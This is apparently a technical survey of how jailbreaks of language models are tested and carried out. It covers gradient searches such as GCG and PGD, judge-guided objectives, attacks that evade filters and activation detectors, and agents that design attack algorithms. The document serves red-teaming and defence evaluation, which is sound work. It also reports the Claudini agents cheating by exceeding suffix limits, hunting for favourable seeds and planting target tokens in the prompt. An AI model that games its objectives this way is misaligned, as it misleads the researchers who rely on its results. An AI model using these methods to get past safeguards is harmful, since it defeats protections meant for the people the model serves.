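If attackers can remove refusals this easily, a developer deciding whether to release weights needs to know what the model can do without them. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes how OpenAI tried to measure this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. The researchers acted as attackers and retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss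 on them with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they had it write and run code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which are contests in breaking into systems set up for the purpose.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" capability in both fields under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological capability available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

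Retraining the model, as OpenAI did, suits open weights better than a jailbreak test does, because it allows the attacker the strongest method available. But the result is an upper limit on the danger only if outsiders can't retrain the model better than OpenAI did, and they can keep trying with newer methods for as long as copies exist.

The GLM-5.3 analysis shows why a release decision needs to measure both how easily a model's refusals can be removed and how capable the model is. A weak model's refusals may be just as easy to remove, with little consequence. But Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on a benchmark of known browser bugs, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release.

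### What a prompt test of an open model still shows

A white-box test in which the attacker can change only the prompt measures how the model behaves with its weights intact. This matters whenever someone other than the attacker runs the model. A user of a hosted service can search for a prompt on a downloaded copy of the model, but the service answers with the original weights. An attacker with gradient access and a single message to send is therefore quite realistic for an open model on a company's server.

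An attacker who can download an open model could often get the same harmful text from an edited copy as from a jailbroken hosted service. Attacking the service makes sense for someone who lacks the hardware to run a large model, or who wants something only the service has, such as access to customer records or permission to take actions. A company that uses an open model for customer support should worry more about these attackers than about someone who wants general instructions for a crime.

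The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says its tests of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, measure robustness against prompt-based jailbreaks. It adds that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are. The tests still showed differences between models. GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more robust against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open models CAISI had evaluated, and it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

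Testers should measure the harmfulness rate without an attack first, in case the model already complies with harmful requests. SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 a set of tasks in offensive cybersecurity and sensitive biology, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity benchmark on it. A gradient search against GLM-5.2 would be informative only on requests that it does refuse.

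The bare model and the hosted service also need separate results. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 several layers of protection, including training to reject malicious tasks and systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The trained refusals are in the weights, so every copy starts with them. Screening and monitoring need extra software, which anyone who downloads the model can leave out. A good result for Z.ai's own service is therefore only weak evidence that the same model will resist jailbreaks on another company's servers.

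### Substitutes for gradients on a closed model

Attackers have less access to a closed model, but they have a reason to attack one because the best closed models are more capable than the best open ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February of that year. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes two closed models from April that showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since AISI began testing. A jailbreak of a leading closed model may therefore be more useful to an attacker than a free copy of an edited open model.

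**Exposed probabilities** are the closest thing to a gradient that an ordinary API can return. If the attacker can see the probability of each token of a compliant opening, they can compute the loss for any prompt and keep the changes that lower it. But the probabilities don't show which changes to try. A 20-token suffix with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 640,000 possible single-token replacements. An attacker with the weights can estimate how each one would affect the loss in a single backward pass. With only probabilities, the attacker has to try replacements one by one, perhaps at random, and the provider can see every query.

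An API may also return only the most probable tokens at each position, such as the top 20. If the attacker's target token is not among them, the attacker learns only that its probability is no higher than the twentieth token's, so the search starts without a usable signal. This is a good reason for a provider to keep the list short, but even a short list helps an attacker who already has a prompt that nearly works.

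**Fine-tuning services** let customers upload examples, on which the provider trains a private version of the model. An attacker could upload examples of compliance to weaken the refusals, as with open weights, though the provider can inspect the examples and test the resulting model before handing it over. If the service reports the loss on the uploaded examples, an attacker could also pair a candidate prompt with a compliant opening and use the loss to score the prompt. Precise training losses therefore reveal part of the information that a provider withholds by hiding probabilities in its API.

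A **surrogate model** is one the attacker holds and uses in place of the target. The attacker computes gradients on an open model and submits the resulting prompt to the closed one. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* counts such prompts as part of a black-box attack because the attacker never needs the target's weights. Gradient-made prompts generally transfer poorly to other models, but an attacker who tries many surrogates needs only one prompt that works on the target.

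A surrogate might work better if it resembles the target, and one way to make it similar is to train it on the target's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and replicate their capabilities. The developers did this to build competing products, and a jailbreak that works on the copy wouldn't necessarily work on the original. Still, the findings make it important to specify how many answers an attacker could collect.

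An attacker who steals a closed model's weights gets the real gradients and can also retrain the model and run it without filters. The defender is then in the same position as a developer who published the weights. A white-box prompt test of a closed model only partly prepares the defender for theft. It shows whether a thief, or someone the thief shares the weights with, could use them to find a prompt that works against the official service. It doesn't measure what the thief could do with the model on their own machines.

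The access a provider allows can decide the outcome of a comparison. Vonk reports that in October 2026 Anthropic's API did not give customers access to Claude's weights or let them write the start of its reasoning. Fasano and colleagues write that the attacks on GLM-5.3 did not succeed against Claude, but they tried only one of the three, the cover story, which Claude refused. The other two were impossible through the API. The comparison is a fair account of what a customer could do, but for those two methods it measures only access and doesn't show how well Claude's refusals would hold up against someone who had the weights.

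A provider can change its API at any time and may offer different features for different models. Testers should therefore specify the date on which the access conditions applied, whether the provider offered fine-tuning, and how many tokens the API returned probabilities for, if any. Without these details, nobody can tell later whether a result still applies.

### The case for testing with the weights

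An attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can do. If S(a) is the probability that attack a succeeds, and both attackers have the same budget, then

max S(a) over text-only attacks ≤ max S(a) over score-access attacks ≤ max S(a) over white-box attacks.

A system that withstood the best white-box attack would also withstand every weaker attacker. The result would still hold if the weights leaked or the provider began to return probabilities, because it didn't depend on keeping either secret. Testers can also search without a rate limit and, when an attack fails, inspect the model to see why.

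The inequality applies only to the best attack of each kind, which nobody knows, and not to the attacks testers run. A crude gradient search may well find fewer jailbreaks than a skilled person who rewrites the request in plain language, so testing only with GCG doesn't cover weaker attackers. A white-box test should include strong text-only attacks alongside the gradient search.

Open weights extend these advantages to outsiders. Wright reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, defended open models partly by arguing that effective safeguards are easier to build when many researchers and developers have access. This argument is reasonable for finding flaws, but repairing them is harder because releasing a corrected version doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded.

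### The case for testing from outside

Most attackers of the leading systems don't have access to the weights, because the most capable and widely used models are closed. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) makes this the main argument for black-box attacks. A provider that wants to know what someone with only an account could do now learns more from a text-only test than from one that uses the weights.

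A text-only test also covers the whole system, because the attacker needs only the system's answers, not a gradient or a score. A filter that either passes or blocks a prompt is a step function of its score. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined, so an attacker can't use it to find a way past the filter. If the filter is a neural network, a white-box tester can use the score before the threshold instead. But a step that rewrites the prompt, takes a majority vote or sends suspicious conversations to a person has no such score.

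The attack proposed in *All you need to break LLMs* takes advantage of this. An attacking model generates candidate prompts for a harmful request, and a judge scores the target's answers. The attacking model is then trained on pairs of prompts, one whose answer scored high and one whose answer scored low, so that it produces more of the successful kind, and the cycle repeats. The target could be a single model or a chain of filters, because the method needs only the target's output. The attack did considerably better than earlier ones against GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, which the researchers reached through an API with a detector whose design they did not know.

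*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* defends the same choice on practical grounds. A technique that works with text-only access and a single message also works for attackers who have more, so fixing what such a test finds is never wasted effort. A low attack success rate in a text-only test is provisional, since the testers may have had a limited budget or not known about a filter that someone else will work out.

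A defence offered for general use should be judged by the white-box test, because its inventors can't know who will deploy it or what will leak. For a particular closed service, the text-only result shows the present risk and the white-box result shows the risk if the weights are stolen, so a provider that holds the weights should run both tests. It makes sense to start with the text-only attacks. If they succeed, the provider has something to fix before running the white-box test. If they fail, the provider still needs the white-box test to find out whether they failed only because the testers had so little access to the model.

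| Situation | Access to assume | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights, run by the attacker | White-box, with retraining | Remove the refusals and train for dangerous abilities, then measure what the model can do |
| Public weights, run by a hosted service | White-box for the model; text-only for private filters | Search on a downloaded copy, submit to the complete service; report the bare model separately |
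| Product with private training on a public base | White-box for the base model; text-only for the product | Search once with the base model's gradients and once with the product's own, and compare |
| Closed model, API returns only text | Text-only, plus surrogate models | Text-only attacks on the complete service and prompts found on surrogates; an internal white-box test in case of a leak |
| Closed model, API returns probabilities | Score access, plus surrogate models | As for text only, with a search guided by the probabilities |
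| Closed model with a fine-tuning service | As for its API, plus retraining within the provider's checks | Whether the service accepts harmful examples, and whether the losses it reports can guide a search |
| Closed model after a theft of its weights | White-box, with retraining | As for public weights, both for the thief's copy and for the official service |
| Defence method offered for general use | White-box, with full knowledge of the design | Gradient search fitted to the defence, together with strong text-only attacks |

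## How gradient search finds an adversarial prompt

An attacker who has the model's weights still has to search for a prompt that works, and most gradient searches are based on GCG. The method appeared in July 2023 in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), and researchers still use it as the baseline. In *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026), GCG succeeded on 11% to 94% of 100 harmful requests, depending on which of five open chat models it attacked.

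### The loss

GCG leaves the harmful request x unchanged and adds a suffix s, usually 20 tokens long. The search minimises the loss on a compliant opening y*:

L(s) = −log p(y* | x, s).

The system prompt and chat template are also part of the input, but they stay fixed.

Zou and colleagues chose to target an opening that agrees to the request and restates it, which keeps the model on the subject. Targeting a complete harmful answer would single out one answer when many would do, and the model might produce others much more easily. Targeting only a word of agreement would be too loose, because a suffix could elicit that word by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

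### One step of the search

A token's embedding comes from a table with one row per token. The lookup can be written as a multiplication. Each position in the suffix has a list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, all of them 0 except for a 1 at the chosen token. Multiplying this list by the table picks out the right embedding. Written this way, the loss has a gradient with respect to every number in the list, including the zeros. For token v at position i it is

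g(i, v) = ∇L(eᵢ) · e_v,

where e_v is the embedding of v and ∇L(eᵢ) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding now at position i. The more negative the number, the more the gradient favours putting v there. One backward pass gives these numbers for every token at every position.

GCG then does the following:

1. For each position, it shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative numbers.
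2. It makes 512 copies of the current suffix. In each copy it picks one position at random and replaces the token there with a random one from that position's shortlist.
3. It runs the model on all 512 candidates and computes the exact loss of each.
4. It keeps the candidate with the lowest loss and starts again from there.

The standard setting repeats this step 500 times, which accounts for the 256,000 search trials. Each step tries about a tenth of the shortlisted substitutions and less than a thousandth of all possible ones. The best candidate then replaces the old suffix, even if its loss is higher.

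AutoPrompt, an earlier method, is nearly identical to GCG, except that it picks one position at each step and runs all its trials there. This difference had a large effect in a test where the attacker had to make the chat version of Llama-2-7B produce exact harmful strings. With the same number of trials, GCG succeeded on 57% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 3%.

The same search can look for a universal suffix by summing the gradients and losses for several requests. It starts with one request and adds the next once the suffix works on all the earlier ones. A suffix tuned on 25 requests against Llama-2-7B worked on 84% of 100 other requests.

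The added tokens can go before the request as well as after it. Eddoubi and colleagues also ran GCG with the tokens placed before the request, which raised the success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 45% to 60% but lowered it on Mistral-7B from 94% to 71%. They then tried each finished string in both positions, which raised the success rate of the strings tuned as prefixes from 83% to 99% on Vicuna-7B. An attacker with a private copy of the system can try both positions there and submit the prompt that works, so a test that allows only suffixes may underestimate how often the attack succeeds.

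### A four-word example

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "cloud", "river", "stone" and "lamp". The suffix is one word long, and the attacker wants the answer to begin with "lamp". Each word's embedding is a pair of numbers (a, b), and the loss happens to be

L(a, b) = 4 − 2a − b + a².

The suffix is currently "cloud", at (0, 0), where the loss is 4 and the gradient is (−2, −1). Extending the slope there in a straight line gives an estimated loss of 4 − 2a − b at any other point (a, b).

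| Word | Embedding | Loss estimated from the gradient | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| cloud (current) | (0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| river | (3, 0) | −2 | 7 |
| stone | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| lamp | (−1, 1) | 5 | 6 |

The gradient ranks "river" well ahead, with an estimated loss of −2. That estimate is impossible, because a negative loss would mean a probability above 1, and the exact loss for "river" is higher than the current word's. With a shortlist of two, GCG would run the model on both "river" and "stone" and keep "stone", which has the lower exact loss. This would raise the probability that the answer begins with "lamp" from about 2% to about 14%. Choosing "river" from the gradient alone would have cut it to about 0.1%.

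The estimate is wrong because it leaves out the a² term, which comes from the curvature of the loss. This term is negligible for small steps, adding only 0.01 at a = 0.1. An attacker changing an image can take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one, but a text attacker has to replace a whole token. The estimate for each substitution also holds the rest of the suffix fixed, so two substitutions that each help alone may cancel out when made together. This is one reason GCG changes a single token per step, while an image attack changes thousands of numbers at once.

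If the gradient is only a rough guide, a somewhat worse gradient should do little harm as long as the attack still chooses among candidates by their exact loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) tested something close to this. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues trained a linear formula to predict the gradient from the model's internal state partway through a forward pass, so that the attack needed no backward passes. On HarmBench, GCG succeeded 50.9% of the time with predicted gradients and 49.4% with exact ones against Qwen2.5-3B, and 19.4% and 17.2% of the time against Llama-2-7B. These differences are well within the margin of error. They also used predicted gradients to change embeddings directly, without checking the choice at each step against the exact loss. With ten steps, this attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-3B 72% of the time using exact gradients and 19%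 using predicted ones.

A random suffix with no search succeeded on 5.9% of requests against Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% against Llama-2-7B. The search clearly helps, but this baseline can't separate the effect of the gradient from the effect of testing many candidates.

### Long steps and well-aimed steps

*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises the way GCG ranks tokens. The fall in loss that the gradient predicts for swapping the current token for v is

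−∇L(eᵢ) · (e_v − eᵢ) = |∇L(eᵢ)| × |e_v − eᵢ| × cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the substitution and the direction of steepest descent. A token can therefore rank highly because it lies in the right direction or simply because it is far away. In the example, cos φ is 0.95 for "stone" and 0.89 for "river", so "stone" is better aimed. But "river" is more than twice as far from "cloud" and gets the higher score. Long steps are also the ones for which a straight-line estimate is least reliable.

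TAO-Attack first shortlists the 256 tokens with the highest cos φ at each position, then samples from them, favouring tokens with a larger predicted fall. With a shortlist of one, it would choose "stone". With a shortlist of two, it would keep both words and, at the paper's settings, pick "river" more than 99% of the time. The correction therefore depends on the shortlist's length, and the exact evaluation is still needed to catch mistakes.

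With everything else the same, the new ranking modestly raised the success rate, from 55% to 65%, and reduced the average number of steps from 687 to 620. The starting suffix may matter more. In the same paper, a refined version of GCG succeeded on every request against Llama-2-7B when it started from a suffix that had worked on an easier request. When it started from a fixed suffix, with up to 1,000 steps per request, it succeeded on 68%. Two teams' "GCG" results may therefore differ widely because their searches started from different suffixes.

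### Blending tokens

Another approach searches over mixtures of tokens, then converts the result back to real tokens. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) replaces the list of zeros and a single 1 with weights that add up to 1. A position might hold 60% "cloud" and 40% "river", and the model receives the corresponding mixture of the two embeddings. The weights can change gradually and at every position at once, so the attacker can use ordinary gradient descent, much as with images. This kind of attack is usually called projected gradient descent, or PGD.

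A gradient step can leave some weights negative or make the total differ from 1. PGD then moves to the nearest valid set of weights by subtracting the same amount from each weight and setting negative results to zero. For example, subtracting 0.1 turns the weights (0.7, 0.5, 0.05, −0.1) into (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). This removes tokens from the mixture, which helps because the final prompt needs exactly one token at each position. A second adjustment concentrates the weights further. After each step, PGD takes the token with the largest weight at each position, computes the exact loss of the resulting prompt, and keeps the best prompt found so far.

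A blended prompt can have a low loss even when the nearest real prompt does not. In one run on the model Falcon-7B-Instruct, PGD narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10, but it reportedly sometimes needed many steps to find a better real prompt. Earlier continuous methods did much worse. GBDA and PEZ, for example, never succeeded on either model in the exact-string test by Zou and colleagues.

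On Vicuna-7B, PGD reached a success rate of 87% in 60 seconds per request, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. An answer counted as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase, which is a lenient test. PGD attacked 25 requests in parallel, so its time per request is an average over them.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) adds two terms to the loss to deal with the gap between blended and real prompts. One controls how spread out the weights are, and the other grows as the weights at a position move away from a single token.

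### Attacking embeddings directly

An attacker who runs the model can also set the embeddings to any values, including values that match no real token. Each embedding in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so a 20-token suffix has 81,920 numbers to adjust. Schwinn and colleagues needed fewer than ten passes on average with this method. Ciosek and colleagues limited how far the embeddings could move, and their ten-step attack with exact gradients still succeeded on 36% of requests against Qwen3-4B and 49% against Llama-2-7B. GCG succeeded on 5% and 17%, respectively, of a slightly different set of requests.

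The three kinds of search are related by an inequality. If all of them control the same positions, then

min L over embeddings ≤ min L over blends ≤ min L over real tokens.

Every real suffix is a blend with all its weight on one token per position, and every blend corresponds to some set of embeddings, but not every set of embeddings corresponds to a real suffix. An embedding attack can therefore reach a very low loss even if no sequence of real tokens comes close, so its success does not show that a prompt someone could type would work. If the best possible embeddings don't work, no tokens in those positions will, but a failed search may have missed the best embeddings. If the attack limits how far the embeddings may move, even the best embeddings it allows may do worse than real tokens, because the embeddings of those tokens may lie outside the limit.

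A hosted service accepts text and looks up the embeddings itself, so the attacker cannot submit embeddings directly. Anyone who can feed embeddings into a model is running it, and could edit the model to remove its refusals instead. A test of the single-turn attacker should therefore not count embedding attacks as jailbreaks. Their speed makes them useful for other purposes, such as producing many examples for training a model to resist attacks.

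### Choosing what to optimise

GCG and PGD can both optimise objectives other than the probability of a fixed opening. The fixed-opening objective doesn't measure what the model writes after the opening, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a stronger attack, and even a perfect search could fail. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemma 1.1 7B. GCG found a suffix that made the chosen opening more than 60% likely, but the model followed the opening with a harmless answer. The objective also doesn't count harmful answers that begin in some other way. A developer could therefore train a model to avoid the usual openings and get a low ASR without making it much safer.

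TAO-Attack keeps the fixed opening but adds a penalty, at first on refusals the model might give after the opening. Once the model produces the opening, the penalty shifts to whatever it currently writes next, because that text has not yet been judged harmful. In the same ablation as before, the success rate rose from 65% to 100% when the first penalty replaced an older technique, a target in which the model admits that its answer is harmful. Some of the gain may come from dropping that technique. The penalties push the model away from particular continuations but don't measure whether the replacement text is harmful.

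**A judge's score** measures this directly. It has no usable gradient, but REINFORCE, a standard technique from reinforcement learning, gets around the problem. At each step the model generates several answers y₁, y₂, …, and the judge gives each a score R between 0 and 1. The search then tries to increase

Σₖ (Rₖ − average of the other scores) × log p(yₖ | x, s).

If three answers score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights are 0.75, −0.3 and −0.45. The search makes the first answer more likely and the other two less likely. It treats the weights as constants, so the gradient passes only through the answers' probabilities.

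Early in a search the model refuses every time, so there is nothing harmful to encourage. Geisler and colleagues therefore include the usual compliant opening among the answers, along with the model's most probable answer, a random one and, once there is one, the most probable harmful answer found so far. The results for 200 HarmBench requests were:

| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, judge's score | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, judge's score |
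|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The new objective helped in every case. The choice between GCG and PGD made a less consistent difference, and PGD had the advantage of adding 25 tokens on each side of the request, while GCG added only 20 at the end. The researchers also attacked a version of Llama 3 8B protected by circuit breakers, a defence that trains the model to disrupt its own internal states when it begins to produce harmful text. GCG's success rate rose from 2% when it targeted the fixed opening to 23% when it used the judge's score. It reached 50% when the search started from harmful answers that the unprotected model had given, but this figure covers only requests on which the attack had already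 beaten the unprotected model.

This objective depends on the judge being accurate. In the GCG runs, the same HarmBench judge guided the search and counted the successes, so a prompt that exploited one of the judge's mistakes would have counted as a jailbreak. In the PGD runs, a different judge guided the search, and the gains were still large on most models. This suggests that the gains didn't come mainly from exploiting the judge's mistakes, although both judges come from HarmBench and may share some of them.

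Geisler and colleagues also separated GCG's two uses of its objective, proposing candidates and selecting among them. They found that the gradient of the fixed-opening objective was good enough for proposing candidates as long as they were selected with the judge-based objective. This fits the four-word example, in which the exact evaluation corrects a poor ranking.

**First-token entropy** needs neither a target nor a judge. A model that is certain to refuse puts nearly all its probability on a few opening words. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, search for a suffix that spreads the probability out, by maximising

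H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

over the possible first tokens v, leaving out control tokens. With four possible openings, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of about 0.17, and equal probabilities give about 1.39. As the entropy rises, compliant openings get a better chance.

The entropy objective helps only an attacker who draws many answers. After 250 steps of GCG against Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 29% of requests with one answer each, compared with 37% for the fixed opening, so it is the weaker objective for an attacker who submits one prompt and reads one answer. When the researchers drew 50 answers and counted a request as broken if any of them was harmful, the entropy objective succeeded on 84% of requests and the fixed opening on 79%. Drawing 50 answers with no suffix gave 46%. The entropy objective also doesn't measure harm, so a suffix that spread the probability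 over a hundred harmless openings would score just as well as one that spread it over a hundred harmful ones.

Beyer and colleagues also tracked how the answers changed during an ordinary GCG run. Refusals became rarer as the run went on, but the answers that complied were no more likely to be seriously harmful. They expected this when the search targeted a fixed opening, because that target rewards only compliance. But they found much the same pattern when the search used the judge's score instead, and could not explain it.

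### Agents that rewrite the search

Researchers have published dozens of variations on GCG, and combining and tuning them is tedious. *Claudini* (March 2026, later revised) uses AI agents to do this work. The main agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, started with code and results for 33 published methods. In each round it proposed a new search algorithm, wrote the code, ran it and studied the result. The agent never wrote adversarial prompts itself. Every method had the same limits on suffix length and computation, measured in FLOPs.

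The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that reads a message and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its methods on one harmful request. The researchers then tested them on 40 other requests, all about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 300 times as much computation per attack. The best existing method got 47.5% of these requests past the classifier. Two independent runs of the agent produced methods that reached 75% and 80%.

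The comparison needed held-out requests because training loss alone would have favoured the method that generalised worse. The best existing method reached a loss of 0.02 on the training request but averaged 0.91 on the held-out requests. The agent's best method reached 0.13 on the training request and averaged 0.23 on the held-out ones. It succeeded on 32 of the 40 held-out requests, against 19 for the existing method. However, the researchers chose which version to report from each run of 100 by its success on those same 40 requests, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should. This seems unlikely to account for the whole gap. Success here means only that the classifier let a harmful request through, and an attacker would still need the model behind it to answer.

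The second experiment was a harder test of whether the methods generalise. The agent had to force Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B each to output ten random tokens. Random tokens have no meaning for a method to exploit, so progress has to come from better optimisation. The researchers then tried the resulting methods, without further development, on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. On 50 new tasks, the best of these methods made the model output a chosen word every time. The strongest published method reached 82%, even after its settings were tuned with Optuna, a standard program for this. Forcing one harmless word tests the search alone. It isn't a jailbreak, because the model has no harmful request to refuse.

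The agents relied heavily on earlier work. With the full library, Claude's best loss on random tokens was 0.12. When it started with only GCG and internet access, its best was 2.12, and it still found and downloaded parts of another published method. GPT-5.5's best loss was 1.06 with the library and 6.03 without it. Most of the improvements came from recombining and tuning existing ideas. The few new ideas mainly helped a stalled search make progress again, for example by changing some tokens at random.

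One of the successful combinations used TAO-Attack's ranking by direction, although TAO-Attack on its own reached only 30% against the safeguard model. The best method for random tokens was developed from a continuous attack that starts with blended tokens and gradually sharpens them, so the poor results of GBDA and PEZ in 2023 do not show that continuous attacks fail in general.

The agents also cheated. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit, search for favourable random seeds and start each run from the previous best suffix. These changes greatly reduced the training loss but did not help on the held-out requests. GPT-5.5 put the ten target tokens in the starting prompt, since the 15-token prompt had room for them. The researchers excluded this version from the main comparison. It did worse than the tuned published methods against Meta-SecAlign.

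## Fitting the attack to the defence

Researchers developed GCG and most of its variants on models with no special protection. When such a search fails against a defended system, either no working prompts remain or the search can't find them. In the second case, the defence looks stronger than it is. GCG succeeded 2% of the time against circuit breakers when it optimised for a fixed opening to the model's reply, and 23% of the time when it optimised for a judge's score. Nasr and colleagues later trained an attacking model against the same defence and reached 100%.

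### Why a generic attack's failure says little

A static attack is a prompt or method that predates the defence. An adaptive attack is one the tester redesigns or re-optimises against that defence. Every published attack has settings, such as the number of steps, that its inventors chose by trying it on the systems of the time. Carlini and colleagues warn that even the best of these attacks may well work poorly against a new defence. They consider tests against static attacks alone to be of very limited use.

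Testers can also get an adaptive attack wrong. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences, most of them for image classifiers. Almost all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence. Using only known techniques, Tramèr and colleagues built simpler attacks that reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences to substantially below what the original papers had claimed.

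Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. That now looks too strong, since the agents in *Claudini* redesigned search algorithms on their own. But those agents worked towards a fixed objective, and Tramèr and colleagues consider choosing the objective the most important part of an adaptive attack.

### Finding what the defence relies on

The procedure has four steps:

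1. Read the defence's description and code, and write down what must be true for it to work.
2. Put that condition into the attacker's objective, so that the search looks for prompts that violate it.
3. Check that the search makes progress, first without the defence and then with it.
4. Increase the budget until a larger one no longer helps.

If the attack still fails, the tester uses what the failed runs showed and starts again.

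Schwinn and colleagues give a short example of the first two steps. Erase-and-check runs a harm detector on pieces of the prompt, so it relies on the harmful request appearing in one of them. They first removed the request and left the compliant opening as the only statement of what they wanted, but this made the search difficult. They then replaced the harmful words in the request with vague ones and kept the specific opening as the target. The search found a suffix that produced the harmful opening, and the detector flagged neither the vague request nor the suffix. The test specification given earlier would forbid this attack because it requires the attacker to submit the original request unchanged, which a real attacker doesn't have to do.

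Safety prompts rely on the model giving the developer's instructions more weight than the user's message. The attacker needs no new term in the loss, because the safety prompt is part of the input. But the attacker has to run the search with the prompt's exact text in place, since a suffix tuned without it may fail when it is present.

Training-based defences rely on future attacks resembling the ones in the training data. The attacker searches against the final weights, so they can look for attacks the training didn't cover. If the developers trained the model to avoid the usual compliant openings, the attacker can optimise for an unusual opening or for a judge's score instead. Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training made image classifiers meaningfully robust only when the developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned.

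Filters rely on harmful text scoring above a threshold, so the attacker adds the filter's score to the loss. If the filter and the model split text into different tokens, their gradients don't correspond token by token. The attacker can then use the model's gradient to propose replacements and the filter's score to help choose among them. An output filter is harder to include because it scores the model's answer, which has to be generated first. One option is to guide the search with finished answers, rating each by the judge's score minus the filter's.

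Activation detectors are easier to include in the attack because they use values that the model already computes from the prompt. One backward pass can give the combined gradient of the compliance loss and the detector's score. *Revisiting JBShield* reports that earlier researchers used this kind of combined search to defeat detectors that use thousands of internal values, so using many values does not by itself make a detector safe.

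### Combining compliance and evasion

Against a detector, the attacker needs a prompt that makes the model comply and also passes inspection. The usual joint objective is

L(s) = L_comply(s) + λ · D(s),

where s is the suffix, L_comply is the loss on the compliant opening, D is the detector's score, and λ is a weight that the attacker chooses. GCG works as before, with this sum in place of the original loss.

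Suppose the search has found three suffixes, and the detector blocks any prompt that scores above 0.5. The numbers are invented.

| Suffix | Compliance loss | Detector score | Outcome | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 3 | Total, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | Model complies, detector blocks | **0.65** | 2.9 | 18.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | Model complies, detector passes | 1.0 | **2.0** | 8.8 |
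| C | 4.0 | 0.1 | Model refuses, detector passes | 4.05 | 4.3 | **6.0** |

Only B is a jailbreak, and the search selects it only if the weight λ is between 1.2 and about 10.7. With a smaller λ, the search selects a prompt that the detector blocks, and with a larger one, it selects a harmless-looking prompt that the model refuses. In both cases the total falls during the search but the attack success rate is zero, so a careless tester could credit the defence for a failure caused by a badly set weight.

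Trying several weights is the obvious remedy. Another is to penalise only the part of the score above the threshold τ:

L(s) = L_comply(s) + λ · max(0, D(s) − τ).

B and C then carry no penalty, and the search selects B for any weight above 1.5. The attacker gains nothing from a score far below the threshold, so there is no reason to give up anything else to get one.

The more terms a loss has, the harder they are to balance. Tramèr and colleagues describe an image defence whose inventors had tested it with a sum of four loss terms, without weighting them carefully. Tramèr's team suspected that the first term dominated and the other three hardly affected the result.

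They also found attack losses that could reach their best value even when the attack failed. One defence had a detector for each image class but used only the one for the class the classifier chose. The original attack raised the highest score among the wrong-class detectors, even if the defence never used that detector. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time, first making the classifier choose it and then raising the score of that class's detector. Accuracy on attacked images fell from 30% to 11%.

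### Averaging over random changes

A defence such as SmoothLLM alters the prompt at random before the model reads it, so the same suffix has a different loss each time. A search that uses one draw per candidate may keep a suffix that was merely lucky. The attacker needs a suffix that works for most draws and therefore minimises the average loss:

L̄(s) = E_r[ L(t_r(s)) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σₖ L(t_rₖ(s)).

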